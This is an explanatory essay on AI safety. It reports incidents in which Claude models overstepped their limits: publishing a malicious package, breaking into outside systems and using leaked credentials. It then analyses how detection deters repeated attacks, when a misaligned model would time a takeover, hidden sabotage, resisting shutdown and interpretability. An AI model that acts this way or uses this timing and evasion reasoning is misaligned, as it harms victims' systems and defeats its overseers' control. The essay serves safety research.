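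The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. After deciding to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, the model needed more than 1,300 further actions to succeed. Much of that effort went into registering an account. The model tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Free computing didn't remove these obstacles, which would have exhausted many people's patience but only delayed the model. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used a login that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

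Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Attacking a simulation would harm nobody, so the model was leaving out a major reason not to attack. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and those copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, and found that it accompanied *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

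When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but continued about as often. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when told outright that it was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated one.

Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the test allowed the attack. It attacked much less often in replays containing hints that the attack was not allowed. An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but this may have been luck, since only 5.5% of replays from that point ended the same way within ten actions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

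Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that Claude had goals beyond the task or tried to escape oversight. But Anthropic was judging its own models, and it hadn't yet studied the Opus 4.6 case as closely as the others. METR has agreed to investigate all four independently.

### Recklessness and rebellion

A model that chose to rebel would be pursuing something its developers would refuse to give it, and would attack because it judged the expected gain worth the risk. The agents in these incidents were trying to pass a test, which their developers also wanted, though not by breaking into other companies. Both kinds of attack can do the same damage to a victim, but they require different defences.

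When Anthropic's testers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A model that had decided to rebel would have no reason to obey such a reminder, and might wait for a better opportunity. A larger penalty could deter that model but have little effect on one that has persuaded itself that nobody will be hurt.

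Anthropic also gave the research model a way to abandon the task without penalty if its test environment had failed. In replays from the point where its original target disappeared, the model always took this option within four turns. In replays from a later point, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns 40% of the time.

Giving a model credit for honestly reporting that a task is impossible is the easiest known way to raise the value of not attacking. Without that credit, an agent that cares only about its score gets nothing for such a report, so *B*, the value of not attacking in Carlsmith's inequality, is zero and almost any chance of success is worth taking. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would need new laws, and a deal needs a promise that the model believes. This credit needs only a change to the scoring, although developers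 would then have to make sure that models didn't give up on tasks they could do.

Even so, the July incident is evidence against the hope that models with small, short-term goals would have no use for power. Of the 100 agents METR sampled, 66 sought shared infrastructure or login credentials, which are modest forms of power, though their only task was to pass a test. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. How far ahead a model must look to meet Carlsmith's condition depends on how long it takes to gain power and use it. In this incident, hundreds of agents working together took control of part of another company's systems within a few days.

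## Repeated attempts, waiting and irreversible losses

Because a model doesn't tire and its tries cost little, an attack can succeed even though each try is almost hopeless.

If each try has a chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

because (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that they all fail. Suppose *p* is one in 100,000. A hundred tries then have a 0.1% chance of producing a success, 100,000 tries have a 63% chance, and a million tries have a chance of more than 99.99%. On average the attacker needs 1/*p* tries, or 100,000, so at $1 a try a success costs $100,000. A person who spent five minutes on each try would need about four years of full-time work, which at $100 an hour would cost more than $800,000.

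If a defender made each try ten times as expensive, the average cost of a success would rise to $1 million. That might stop a criminal but would do less to stop a misaligned model whose developer pays for the computing.

### Why detection can matter more than price

Now suppose that the defender notices each failed try with probability *d*, and that noticing one ends the attack. A try can succeed, with probability *p*, or it can fail and alert the defender, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Unnoticed failures only prolong the attack, so the chance that success comes before detection is

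*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* still at one in 100,000, the results are as follows:

| Chance of noticing a failed try (*d*) | Chance that the attacker succeeds first |
|---|---|
| 0 | Certain in time |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |

When *d* is 1%, the attack lasts only about 100 tries on average, so an attacker gains little from being able to afford a million tries. Making each try ten times as expensive leaves the chance of success at one in 1,000, as long as the attacker can still pay for a few hundred tries. Noticing ten times as many failures cuts the chance to one in 10,000.

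This depends on the attack really ending. If a bank closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster can open another. With *d* at 1%, an attacker who returns every time will be detected about 1,000 times before succeeding. New starts at $10 each add only $10,000 to the original $100,000, while new starts at $10,000 each add $10 million. A developer who notices an attempt but restarts the same model on the same task lets it try again with almost no setback.

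Somebody also has to act on the alarm. Suppose a developer's models take ten million harmless actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them. Staff then receive 1,000 false alarms a day. If they can check only a tenth of all alarms and the monitor flags 10% of failed attacks, *d* is just 1%.

### Copies that think alike

Both formulas assume that the tries are independent, but copies of one model may all try the same thing. If a million copies do so under the same conditions, they have in effect made one try, and the chance that any of them succeeds falls from near certainty to one in 100,000. The average number of successes is still ten, because in the rare case where one copy succeeds, all million do.

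Uncertainty about the defence has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw that each try has a one in 10,000 chance of finding, and a 90% chance that it has no such flaw. Averaged over the two cases, a try still has a one in 100,000 chance of success. But a million tries now have only about a 10% chance of succeeding even once, because they can succeed only if the flaw exists.

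Copies that communicate can do better than independent ones. If one of 100,000 possible passwords is correct, copies that divide the list will need about 50,000 guesses in total on average, half as many as copies that guess at random and repeat one another's wrong guesses. Copies that communicate can also share a method that works, as the agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Similar failures are also harder to detect, but easier to stop once detected. If a monitor has a 1% chance of detecting each of 100 independent failures, it has a 63% chance of detecting at least one. If the failures are identical and the monitor treats them identically, that chance is only 1%, but a single alarm is then enough for the developer to stop them all.

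### The case for waiting

A model that waits for a good opportunity can avoid failed attempts, leaving the defender only its preparations to detect. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to show no sign of misalignment until it was nearly certain to win once it acted openly. If waiting raises the chance of success per attempt from one in 100,000 to 90%, the attacker needs about one attempt, and a monitor that detects 1% of failures is almost useless.

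Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional model of 2028, CoCo-Q, that wants power but knows it is too weak to take it. It finds several security flaws in its data centre, but none is promising enough to justify the risk of detection. So it mostly does its work, quietly sabotages some safety research, and never attempts a takeover, though a more capable successor later succeeds in one.

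But it isn't clear what CoCo-Q gains by waiting. A trained model doesn't necessarily become more capable over time, and its developer will soon replace it. Waiting helps only if a successor takes power and then uses it for something CoCo-Q wants. Redwood Research considers several ways this could happen and finds all of them doubtful. A successor that is trained differently may have different goals. CoCo-Q could try to pass on its own goals, but it would have to do secretly what its developers had failed to do openly with theirs. It also can't agree on terms with a successor that doesn't exist yet. It could agree on terms with people, which is one reason Redwood Research thinks such a model might accept a deal with them.

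Waiting makes more sense for a model that expects to stay in service, or whose successors are likely to share its goals.

### The case for haste

*Can the AI afford to wait?* makes the fullest argument that a misaligned model might have to hurry. Further training might change the model's goal, which would be a catastrophe from its point of view. Its developer might also abandon the model for unrelated reasons, such as because a better one arrives or the company's chief executive is dismissed. The post suggests that the model would weigh this "goal decay" against the chance that it gains by waiting, since its odds of success improve over time.

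Suppose a takeover has a 10% chance of success now, and the chance rises by five percentage points a month until it reaches 90%. The best time to try depends on how likely the model and its goal are to survive each month:

| Monthly chance of survival | Best time to try | Chance of success then | Overall chance, seen from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | After 16 months | 90% | 77% |
| 85% | After 4 months | 30% | 16% |
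| 70% | After 1 month | 15% | 10.5% |
| 50% | At once | 10% | 10% |

Frequent retraining therefore pushes a model towards earlier and weaker attempts, which people are more likely to defeat. The post suggests that the first AI capable of attempting a takeover could still be worse than people at many mental tasks, so defences that would be useless against a superintelligence might work against it.

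Replacing models quickly also creates more potential attackers. A model with a 50% chance of surviving each month lasts about two months on average, so a developer might go through eight models in 16 months. If each made one attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 57%. The developer has to learn enough from each failed attempt to make the next one harder.

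The table also assumes that the model wants to try. In Carlsmith's terms, a model with a good alternative, or with much to lose from failure, might not find a 10% chance worth taking. *Can the AI afford to wait?* allows that the model might negotiate, or might stay quiet because it decides that it has nothing to gain from speaking up.

A small change of goal might not be a disaster for the model either. If it wants paperclips and retraining would make it want blue paperclips, it may still prefer to wait. But according to the post, the difficulty with accepting small changes is that halfway through a large change, the rest looks small, so the model may no longer object to what it would have refused at the start.

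Developers could even make models act hastily by punishing them. After OpenAI withdrew the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident, some people online suggested that future agents would conclude they might as well attempt something bigger if minor misbehaviour already brings the heaviest penalty. *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior* replies that developers soon retire nearly every model anyway. The median OpenAI or Anthropic model has stayed in public use for about a year and a half, and most internal test versions don't last that long. A model with long-term goals therefore loses little by being withdrawn, provided its developer keeps a copy, as OpenAI did. The post argues that such a model has far more to gain from a future in which no misaligned superintelligence seizes everything.

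That is reassuring only if the model expects someone to run it again one day or give it some of what it wants. Otherwise, it has a reason to act before the year and a half is up.

Defences may also improve while a model waits. Carlsmith expects the first superintelligent AI to appear in a world that slightly weaker systems have already changed, partly by strengthening computer security and testing methods for monitoring AI. He also warns that these systems might join the new one against people, in which case it would have gained allies by waiting.

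### Whether the first attempts would give warning

Waiting would be even more dangerous if a model could hide how capable it was. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a model could do this for long. Developers constantly train models to do impressive things, so training selects against any model that underperforms. People should therefore see slightly less capable systems before they encounter one that could overpower them. This is a good reason to expect warning of what models can do, but a model can show all its abilities in training without revealing its goals.

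Some models may misjudge their chances. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player famous for charging in before his team was ready, argues that at every known level of intelligence some minds act foolishly some of the time. Overconfident AI systems would then attack first and alert everyone else, so repeated attempts would help the defender. If each of 50 different models independently had a 5% chance of attacking too soon, the chance that at least one did would be about 92%. That chance could be far lower if the models came from similar training and shared the same good judgement.

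Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagreed about how well AI systems would time an attack. One expected some barely capable systems to attack too early and others to wait too long. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would reason quite well, although weaker systems might act recklessly before then. If the second reader is right, the early failures will come mostly from systems that were never a serious threat, and developers will have to work out how much they can learn from those failures about more dangerous systems.

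### Losses that banks can tolerate

The chance of a successful attack matters less if people can recover from the loss. Banks and card networks let a lot of fraud through and treat it as a running cost. Suppose a network handles a million payments of $50, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent. The network can expect about 1,000 frauds, and if they are independent, the number will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of cases. The total loss would be about $50,000, which the network could cover by charging ten cents on every $100.

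Trying to stop every fraud could easily cost more than letting some through. A stricter check that blocked all 1,000 frauds but also refused 1% of honest payments would turn away 10,000 customers.

This works because each loss is limited and somebody can compensate for it. The bank can refund the customer, cancel the card and issue another, and US law caps a cardholder's loss from a stolen credit card at $50. The losses are also regular enough for a bank to budget for them or an insurer to cover them. But if a flaw let thieves charge every card on the same afternoon, the losses would no longer be independent and nobody would have set aside enough money.

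### Low-stakes alignment

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano identifies a part of the alignment problem that resembles card fraud. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions. They care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the AI starts behaving badly, retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

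He makes this precise by comparing the AI with an aligned one. In a low-stakes setting, the total loss should be at most roughly

*ρ·k·√T*

where *ρ* is the most that any single decision can cost, *k* is how many decisions pass before retraining takes effect, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Suppose one decision can cost at most $100 and retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit is $10 per decision over 100 million decisions, and $1 per decision over ten billion. The total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss shrinks.

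Developers can lower the limit by giving the AI less authority, which reduces *ρ*, or by correcting it sooner, which reduces *k*. The delay *k* is much like the time for detection and response in Schwartau's rule.

Mathematicians can prove the limit for certain simple training problems but not for the neural networks behind modern AI, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. The limit assumes that developers can score each decision correctly. Christiano chose the low-stakes case so that researchers could work on finding a good objective without also having to prevent sudden disasters.

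The argument fails if an AI can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. One decision could then lose everything, and the limit would be meaningless. Christiano calls this high-stakes part of the problem "handling catastrophes". A small average loss offers little protection in such cases, because nobody may be left to retrain the AI.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. Even there, things could go badly wrong one step at a time if people can't understand what the AI is doing. A bank would have the same problem with a fraud that neither it nor its customers recognised, because no one would ask for a refund.

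One reader of *Low stakes alignment* later concluded that existing methods had largely solved the low-stakes problem. That seems too optimistic, because the UK AI Security Institute caught leading models cheating in roughly one run in ten. But most such cheating does little harm, and developers can keep training against it.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's best-known argument concerns the high-stakes part. *AGI Ruin* contends that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He thinks the problem is solvable, and expects that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He doesn't ask for perfection either, and would accept a powerful AI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His complaint is that scientists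 normally learn from failures, but a failure here would kill everyone who could learn from it.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but he doubts that the lessons will carry over. Developers have to train the AI while it is too weak to be dangerous and then rely on it to behave well once it is dangerous. Some problems may appear only at the later stage, such as an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. He guesses that this kind of deception is about average in how early it appears, which would mean that about half of the problems first appear after it.

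Suppose the critical try has a 50% chance of failing, and half of that risk comes from problems that also appear in weaker systems. If developers learn from ten early failures, and each lesson removes a fifth of the remaining risk from those problems, that part of the risk falls from 25% to about 3%. The lessons don't reduce the other 25%, so the total risk is still about 28%. If all the problems appeared in weaker systems, the same ten lessons would reduce the total risk to about 5%.

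Christiano agrees that the critical try has to succeed, but replies that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can learn nothing useful about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He expects many of those failures to be informative, and thinks researchers can study deception in particular before it becomes dangerous. He also sees no reason for a sudden leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training their models as the models gradually become more capable.

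But Christiano also thinks a catastrophe could well be an abrupt coup. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so their early failures may not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

The dispute continued after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, listed three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to Clara Collier's critical review of the book, argued that people may learn something when a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, but they still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed. In the comments under that response, Collier also took up the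 question of what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

Collier replied that no particular level of intelligence makes an AI able to take over the world. The AI would have to solve many practical problems, and some, such as engineering new organisms, may require slow experiments however clever it is. She expects a wide range of systems that outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity on their own, and thinks much depends on how people respond to them. She concludes only that the book hasn't shown that disaster is certain.

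One of Collier's critics answered that safeguards have repeatedly failed in ways their designers didn't foresee. In the book's example, companies trained models in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get round the refusals by asking in Portuguese. That failure was small and correctable, which supports Collier's view. It also shows that a safeguard can work under the conditions its designers tested and fail under others, and Yudkowsky worries about this kind of failure on the critical try.

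The Hugging Face break-in was also a failure that people survived and could investigate. How much such failures help depends on what developers change afterwards. *Can the AI afford to wait?* ends by asking how people who had defeated a first takeover attempt could prevent a better one.

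## Making failures hard to find, or removing the search for them

On a critical try, developers can't correct a failure afterward, so they need reason to believe beforehand that the AI won't come across the rare situation in which it would do something terrible. Christiano once proposed making such situations so hard to find that no realistic search would reach them. Yudkowsky would rather not run a search that could do harm if it succeeded.

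### Multiplying the difficulty

Christiano called his 2016 proposal *security amplification*. He measured a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, and looked for a procedure that would multiply that difficulty each time developers applied it.

A careful person who judges an AI's work makes occasional random mistakes, and developers can remove most of those by combining several people's answers. But some inputs, such as a clever and misleading argument, would fool this person every time. The same inputs would fool ten copies of the person, and a model trained to imitate the person would probably inherit the weakness.

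Christiano's remedy was to divide the work among the copies so that none of them sees the whole input. One copy splits a question into simpler ones and passes them to other copies, which split them again. An attacker has to get something harmful through this process intact. Developers then train a model to imitate the whole group, form a new group from copies of that model, and repeat. This needs to make the model harder to fool, but it doesn't need to make it cleverer.

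Suppose a bad input turns up once in 100 million random tries, and each round makes it 1,000 times rarer. Adding ten bits to a cipher's key makes the key harder to guess by about the same factor. If each try costs a tenth of a cent, finding a bad input costs $100,000 at the start and $100 trillion after three rounds.

Christiano illustrated the idea by supposing that the person fails badly on reading the words "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows this, so nobody can filter the phrase out. When a message containing it reaches the group, one copy sees only "not", another sees "playing" and another sees "solitaire". Each can answer questions about its own word, and together they work out what the phrase means without any copy reading the whole phrase.

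In a harder version, a copy also fails if it thinks of the phrase, so an attacker could write a message that leads it to do so. Christiano proposed having the copies choose their wording partly at random, which makes it hard to force one exact phrase on them. A copy might still think of the phrase by chance, but combining several answers corrects for rare, random failures. He thought nothing could be done if the phrase were as common as "one more".

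### An argument that survives every check

Splitting up sentences doesn't protect against a bad argument, because somebody eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano hoped the group could judge this indirectly. One copy would look at a list of the steps that led another copy to accept the argument, and ask whether those steps justified the conclusion rather than whether the argument felt right.

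An attacker might still find an argument that persuades its first reader, then persuades whoever examines how that reader came to accept it, and so on through any number of rounds of examination. Christiano called this a *fixed point*. If an attacker needs a trillion tries to find one, adding more rounds can't make the system harder to attack than that.

He had great trouble thinking of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and he wasn't sure such an argument would count as a flaw, since people would accept it for reasons they endorsed on reflection. This is only partly reassuring, because people can reflect carefully on an argument and still miss a false premise, especially if the AI that supplied the argument knows more about the subject than they do.

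### How simple is safe?

The method needs a safe starting point. The copies can't go on splitting questions forever, so the simplest questions, which they have to answer directly, must be too simple to contain an attack. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tried to define "simple" by imagining someone who picks questions at random by any sensible, well-meaning method. If a question *Q* comes up with probability *μ(Q)*, its complexity is

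*k(Q) = −log<sub>2</sub> μ(Q)*

in bits, so a question that is half as likely has one more bit of complexity.

Splitting a question helps only if the parts are simpler than the whole. They often will be, because many questions share the same parts. "When did it happen?" might come up in deciding whether some event caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. Christiano assumed that half of the random questions come from picking a larger question and then one of its parts. Suppose each question has 16 parts, and 100 questions with a probability of one in a billion each share a part. That part then has a probability of at least 100/32, or about three, in a billion, which makes it simpler than any of the 100 questions. The calculation guarantees this only if more than 32 such questions share the part. Christiano said that this definition of simplicity couldn't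 be right and expected someone to find a better one.

He also considered how people could test the starting point. Ten testers who each tried a question every 30 seconds would get through about two million a year. He guessed that with a little skill they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random picking would, so their year's work might equal 20 million to two billion random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> random questions would not contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but not that 10<sup>30</sup> wouldn't, and he didn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear. That leaves a range from about 27 to 100 bits, which is far too wide to design a system around.

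Later measurements use people's time or money instead of random questions. The time that the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed for a jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, or a little over five bits. Developers can evidently make attacks harder, but that gain came from a company's hard work on its safeguards over six months, not from a procedure it could simply run again to gain another five bits.

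### Why splitting up the work is not enough

Christiano's method removes only the flaws that come from the person. Each time developers train a model to imitate the group, the training adds new flaws, and the final model can be no more secure than the learning process allows. KataGo, a Go program that lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained to beat it, shows how serious such flaws can be. It had learned mainly by playing against itself, so it can't have got its weakness by copying a human teacher.

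When Christiano republished the proposal in 2019, he added a note saying that dividing the work among copies clearly couldn't succeed on its own, but he still found the general approach plausible. One difficulty is that people can't break down everything they know how to do. A translator may turn a French sentence into good English without being able to explain how. If no copy is allowed to see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept such losses if the group could still reason its way to arbitrarily difficult conclusions and learn what it lacked from outside, but it was an open question whether it could.

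The group might also misbehave even if each copy behaves well. One copy might consider what the user wants, and another what action would best satisfy those wants. Both questions seem harmless, but the answer to the second might be to take a decision away from the user.

### Estimating failures that nobody can find

Few people still discuss security amplification under that name. Developers usually deal with rare failures through *adversarial training*, in which testers look for inputs that make a model behave badly and the developers train the model on those inputs. In an early test, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built a tool to help people find failures in a filter meant to keep injuries out of a model's stories (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*).

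Adversarial training can't correct a failure that no tester finds. Users may try things the testers didn't think of, attackers may search for longer than the testers did, and a deceptive model may behave well whenever it suspects a test. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano leads, therefore wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically without having to find an input that makes it do so. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

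ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an action that is catastrophic only if 20 internal signals are all very strong at once. If each signal is very strong one time in 100, independently of the others, all 20 are very strong together one time in 10<sup>40</sup>. Testing would almost certainly never find such a case, but someone who understood the signals could still calculate its probability.

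The calculation depends heavily on the signals being independent. If one hidden condition switches on all 20, the chance might be one in 100 instead of one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake of assuming independence with a thief who finds all seven hidden keys in the same way as the first.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, explained in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that very small chances of failure can rise a great deal when a model moves from tests to real use, because the inputs are different. In a billion test runs, developers might see no examples of a failure that happens less than once in a billion runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) makes the problem measurable by reducing it to estimating how likely a model is to produce one particular token that it almost never produces.

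A rough estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe could be enough to expose a deceptive one. Even a deceptive model that is extremely good at recognising tests will misjudge its situation perhaps once in a trillion times and act on its real aims. An honest model would almost never cause a complicated catastrophe by accident. Developers could see that the first probability was much larger than the second without knowing either precisely.

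In ARC's early experiments, its methods did no better than importance sampling, a standard technique that draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare event. By mid-2026 ARC had an algorithm that could estimate the average output of a simple kind of neural network from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, more efficiently than running the network on samples. But this result is an average over networks with random weights, and trained networks behave very differently because of what they have learned. ARC did not yet fully understand how to account for that learning in any non-trivial case.

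Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what the program does with each input. If training could scramble a network this way, inspecting the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the network throughout training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms.

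In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He gave a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before then, and described ARC's approach as the best single backup. In the introduction to his podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel summarised Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

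No proven method has replaced security amplification. If ARC succeeds, developers will be able to measure and reduce failures too rare for any attacker to have found yet, which was Christiano's goal in 2016.

### Whether a neural network's flaws are finite

Mozilla hopes to find every flaw in Firefox because people designed the browser in parts they can reason about. Could developers of neural networks hope for the same?

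A model accepts only so much text, so the number of inputs that make it misbehave is finite, but that doesn't help if the number is 10<sup>100</sup>. Mozilla is counting the causes of failures instead. One mistake in a program can make an astronomical number of inputs cause failures, and correcting a few lines prevents all of those failures. To do the same for a neural network, people would have to trace its bad behaviour to a manageable number of causes and be able to correct each one.

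Nobody designs the parts of a neural network. The closest things it has to parts are *neurons*, small units that each respond to some pattern and influence later units. For years, most researchers thought that individual neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be understood. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional models to separate the concepts, and studied those concepts instead of the neurons.

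Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged that view in late 2026. It looked separately at the positive and negative sides of each neuron's response in the language model Qwen3-32B, and estimated that about 90% of these sides had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things has often expanded from a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

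In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Better tools and changes in how developers build models each account for part of the difference. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak responses and on what counts as one job.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations using neurons need no more units than explanations using specially trained features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron promoted the word "John"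 for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel, so its seemingly unrelated triggers led to the same output.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that strongly activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions worked less well as replacements for the neurons. When the researchers replaced a neuron's responses with ones predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that such a substitution could have restored.

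These results make neural networks look more like software than they did a year earlier, but a large model still has a great many parts. Tigges and colleagues found that they could silence the weakest 92.2% of the neuron responses they studied while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep to stay within that same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

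If 3% of those 286,000 neurons were as hard to explain as the leftover ones in Cammarata's audit, the largest model would use more than 8,000 unexplained neurons for every word fragment it processes. Explaining each neuron separately wouldn't be enough either. ARC points out that no single neuron can be deceptive, because deception, like other thinking, depends on how the parts work together. The 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs, and a harmful plan could involve far more than two neurons. Programmers keep such combinations under control by limiting how one part of a program can affect another, but training puts no comparable limits on neurons.

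Interpretability research also mostly describes how neurons respond to text researchers already have. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one of the field's original purposes was to predict harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. A description that is right for billions of ordinary passages may be wrong for a strange passage an attacker is looking for.

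Correcting a flaw is also harder in a network than in ordinary software, where a programmer who deletes a faulty function can be sure that it is gone. Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which is called *unlearning*. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous facts about cybersecurity and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

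Mozilla's premise therefore only partly applies. People can now interpret many of a network's components, which could help them trace a failure to its cause. But they can't yet list all the ways those components might combine to do harm, or have much confidence that they have completely removed a cause.

### Not running the search

Developers who can't find every failure could at least avoid building a system that searches for the ones they missed. Under Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, developers should design a powerful AI so that it never comes into conflict with the people who run it. Everything the AI computes follows, however indirectly, from choices its developers made. If part of it is looking for a way to outwit them, they have already made a mistake, even if the search finds nothing.

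This changes the order in which developers should think about safeguards. Suppose an AI isn't ready to use the internet. Developers should first ask how to build it so that it wouldn't do anything on the internet even if somebody connected it by accident. Then they should run it on disconnected computers anyway. They shouldn't rely on disconnection alone, because they can't be sure they have thought of every way out the AI might find. Similarly, a nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but nobody runs the reactor expecting a meltdown and relying on the shell to contain it.

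Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to keep an AI from doing harm. *Directing* means getting it to want the right thing. *Limiting* means keeping it from thinking or acting in areas where its developers haven't yet aligned it. *Opposing* means assuming it would do the wrong thing if it could, and trying to stop it.

| Approach | Internet access | Shutdown button |
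|---|---|---|
| Directing | The AI uses the internet well because it wants good results | The AI wants people to be able to shut it down, and doesn't try to influence their decision |
| Limiting | The AI ignores the connection until its developers approve its use | The AI makes no plans that involve the button |
| Opposing | The developers disconnect the computer and block its radio signals | A lever cuts the electricity if the AI doesn't stop |

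Most defences in computer security work by opposing attackers, because defenders can't choose attackers' goals. AI developers have some influence over their models' goals, and under the non-adversarial principle, they should use it before trying to oppose the model.

Safeguards can themselves bring an AI into conflict with its developers. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), Yudkowsky advises developers to ask how to prevent this for each safeguard. He thinks they should generally aim for an AI that leaves its safeguards alone, not one that is enthusiastic about them, because an AI that badly wanted to stay inside its box might build a second AI outside to keep it there. But an AI that is indifferent to its safeguards and can rewrite its own code may leave out a safeguard it has no reason to keep.

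### Useful plans contain unwanted ones

The non-adversarial principle is hard to follow because a search for something useful tends to include searches for things nobody wanted. A clever enough AI looking for the best way to fetch coffee will notice that it can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off. It then has a reason to look for ways to prevent that.

Designers might respond by making the AI want to have a shutdown button, but it would then want the button never to be pressed. If they also make it want the button pressed whenever people choose to press it, it has a reason to influence that choice. If they make it want to shut down once someone has pressed the button, it might first build another agent to fetch the coffee. Each correction blocks one plan but leaves the AI's original reason for resisting shutdown in place.

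Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives this pattern its name. Suppose an AI's goal is to make people happy, and its developers notice that it plans to give everyone heroin. They add a large penalty for heroin. The AI still chooses whatever scores highest, which is now a slightly different drug.

Suppose the heroin plan scores 100, another 39 harmful plans score from 99 down to 61, one point apart, and the plan the developers intended scores 60. If the developers ban the heroin plan, the AI can switch to the next one and lose only one point. To get the plan they intended, they have to ban all 40 harmful plans, and they have to think of each ban before the AI carries out that plan. This resembles what security people call displacement, in which a blocked attacker moves to another victim, except that the AI moves to another plan.

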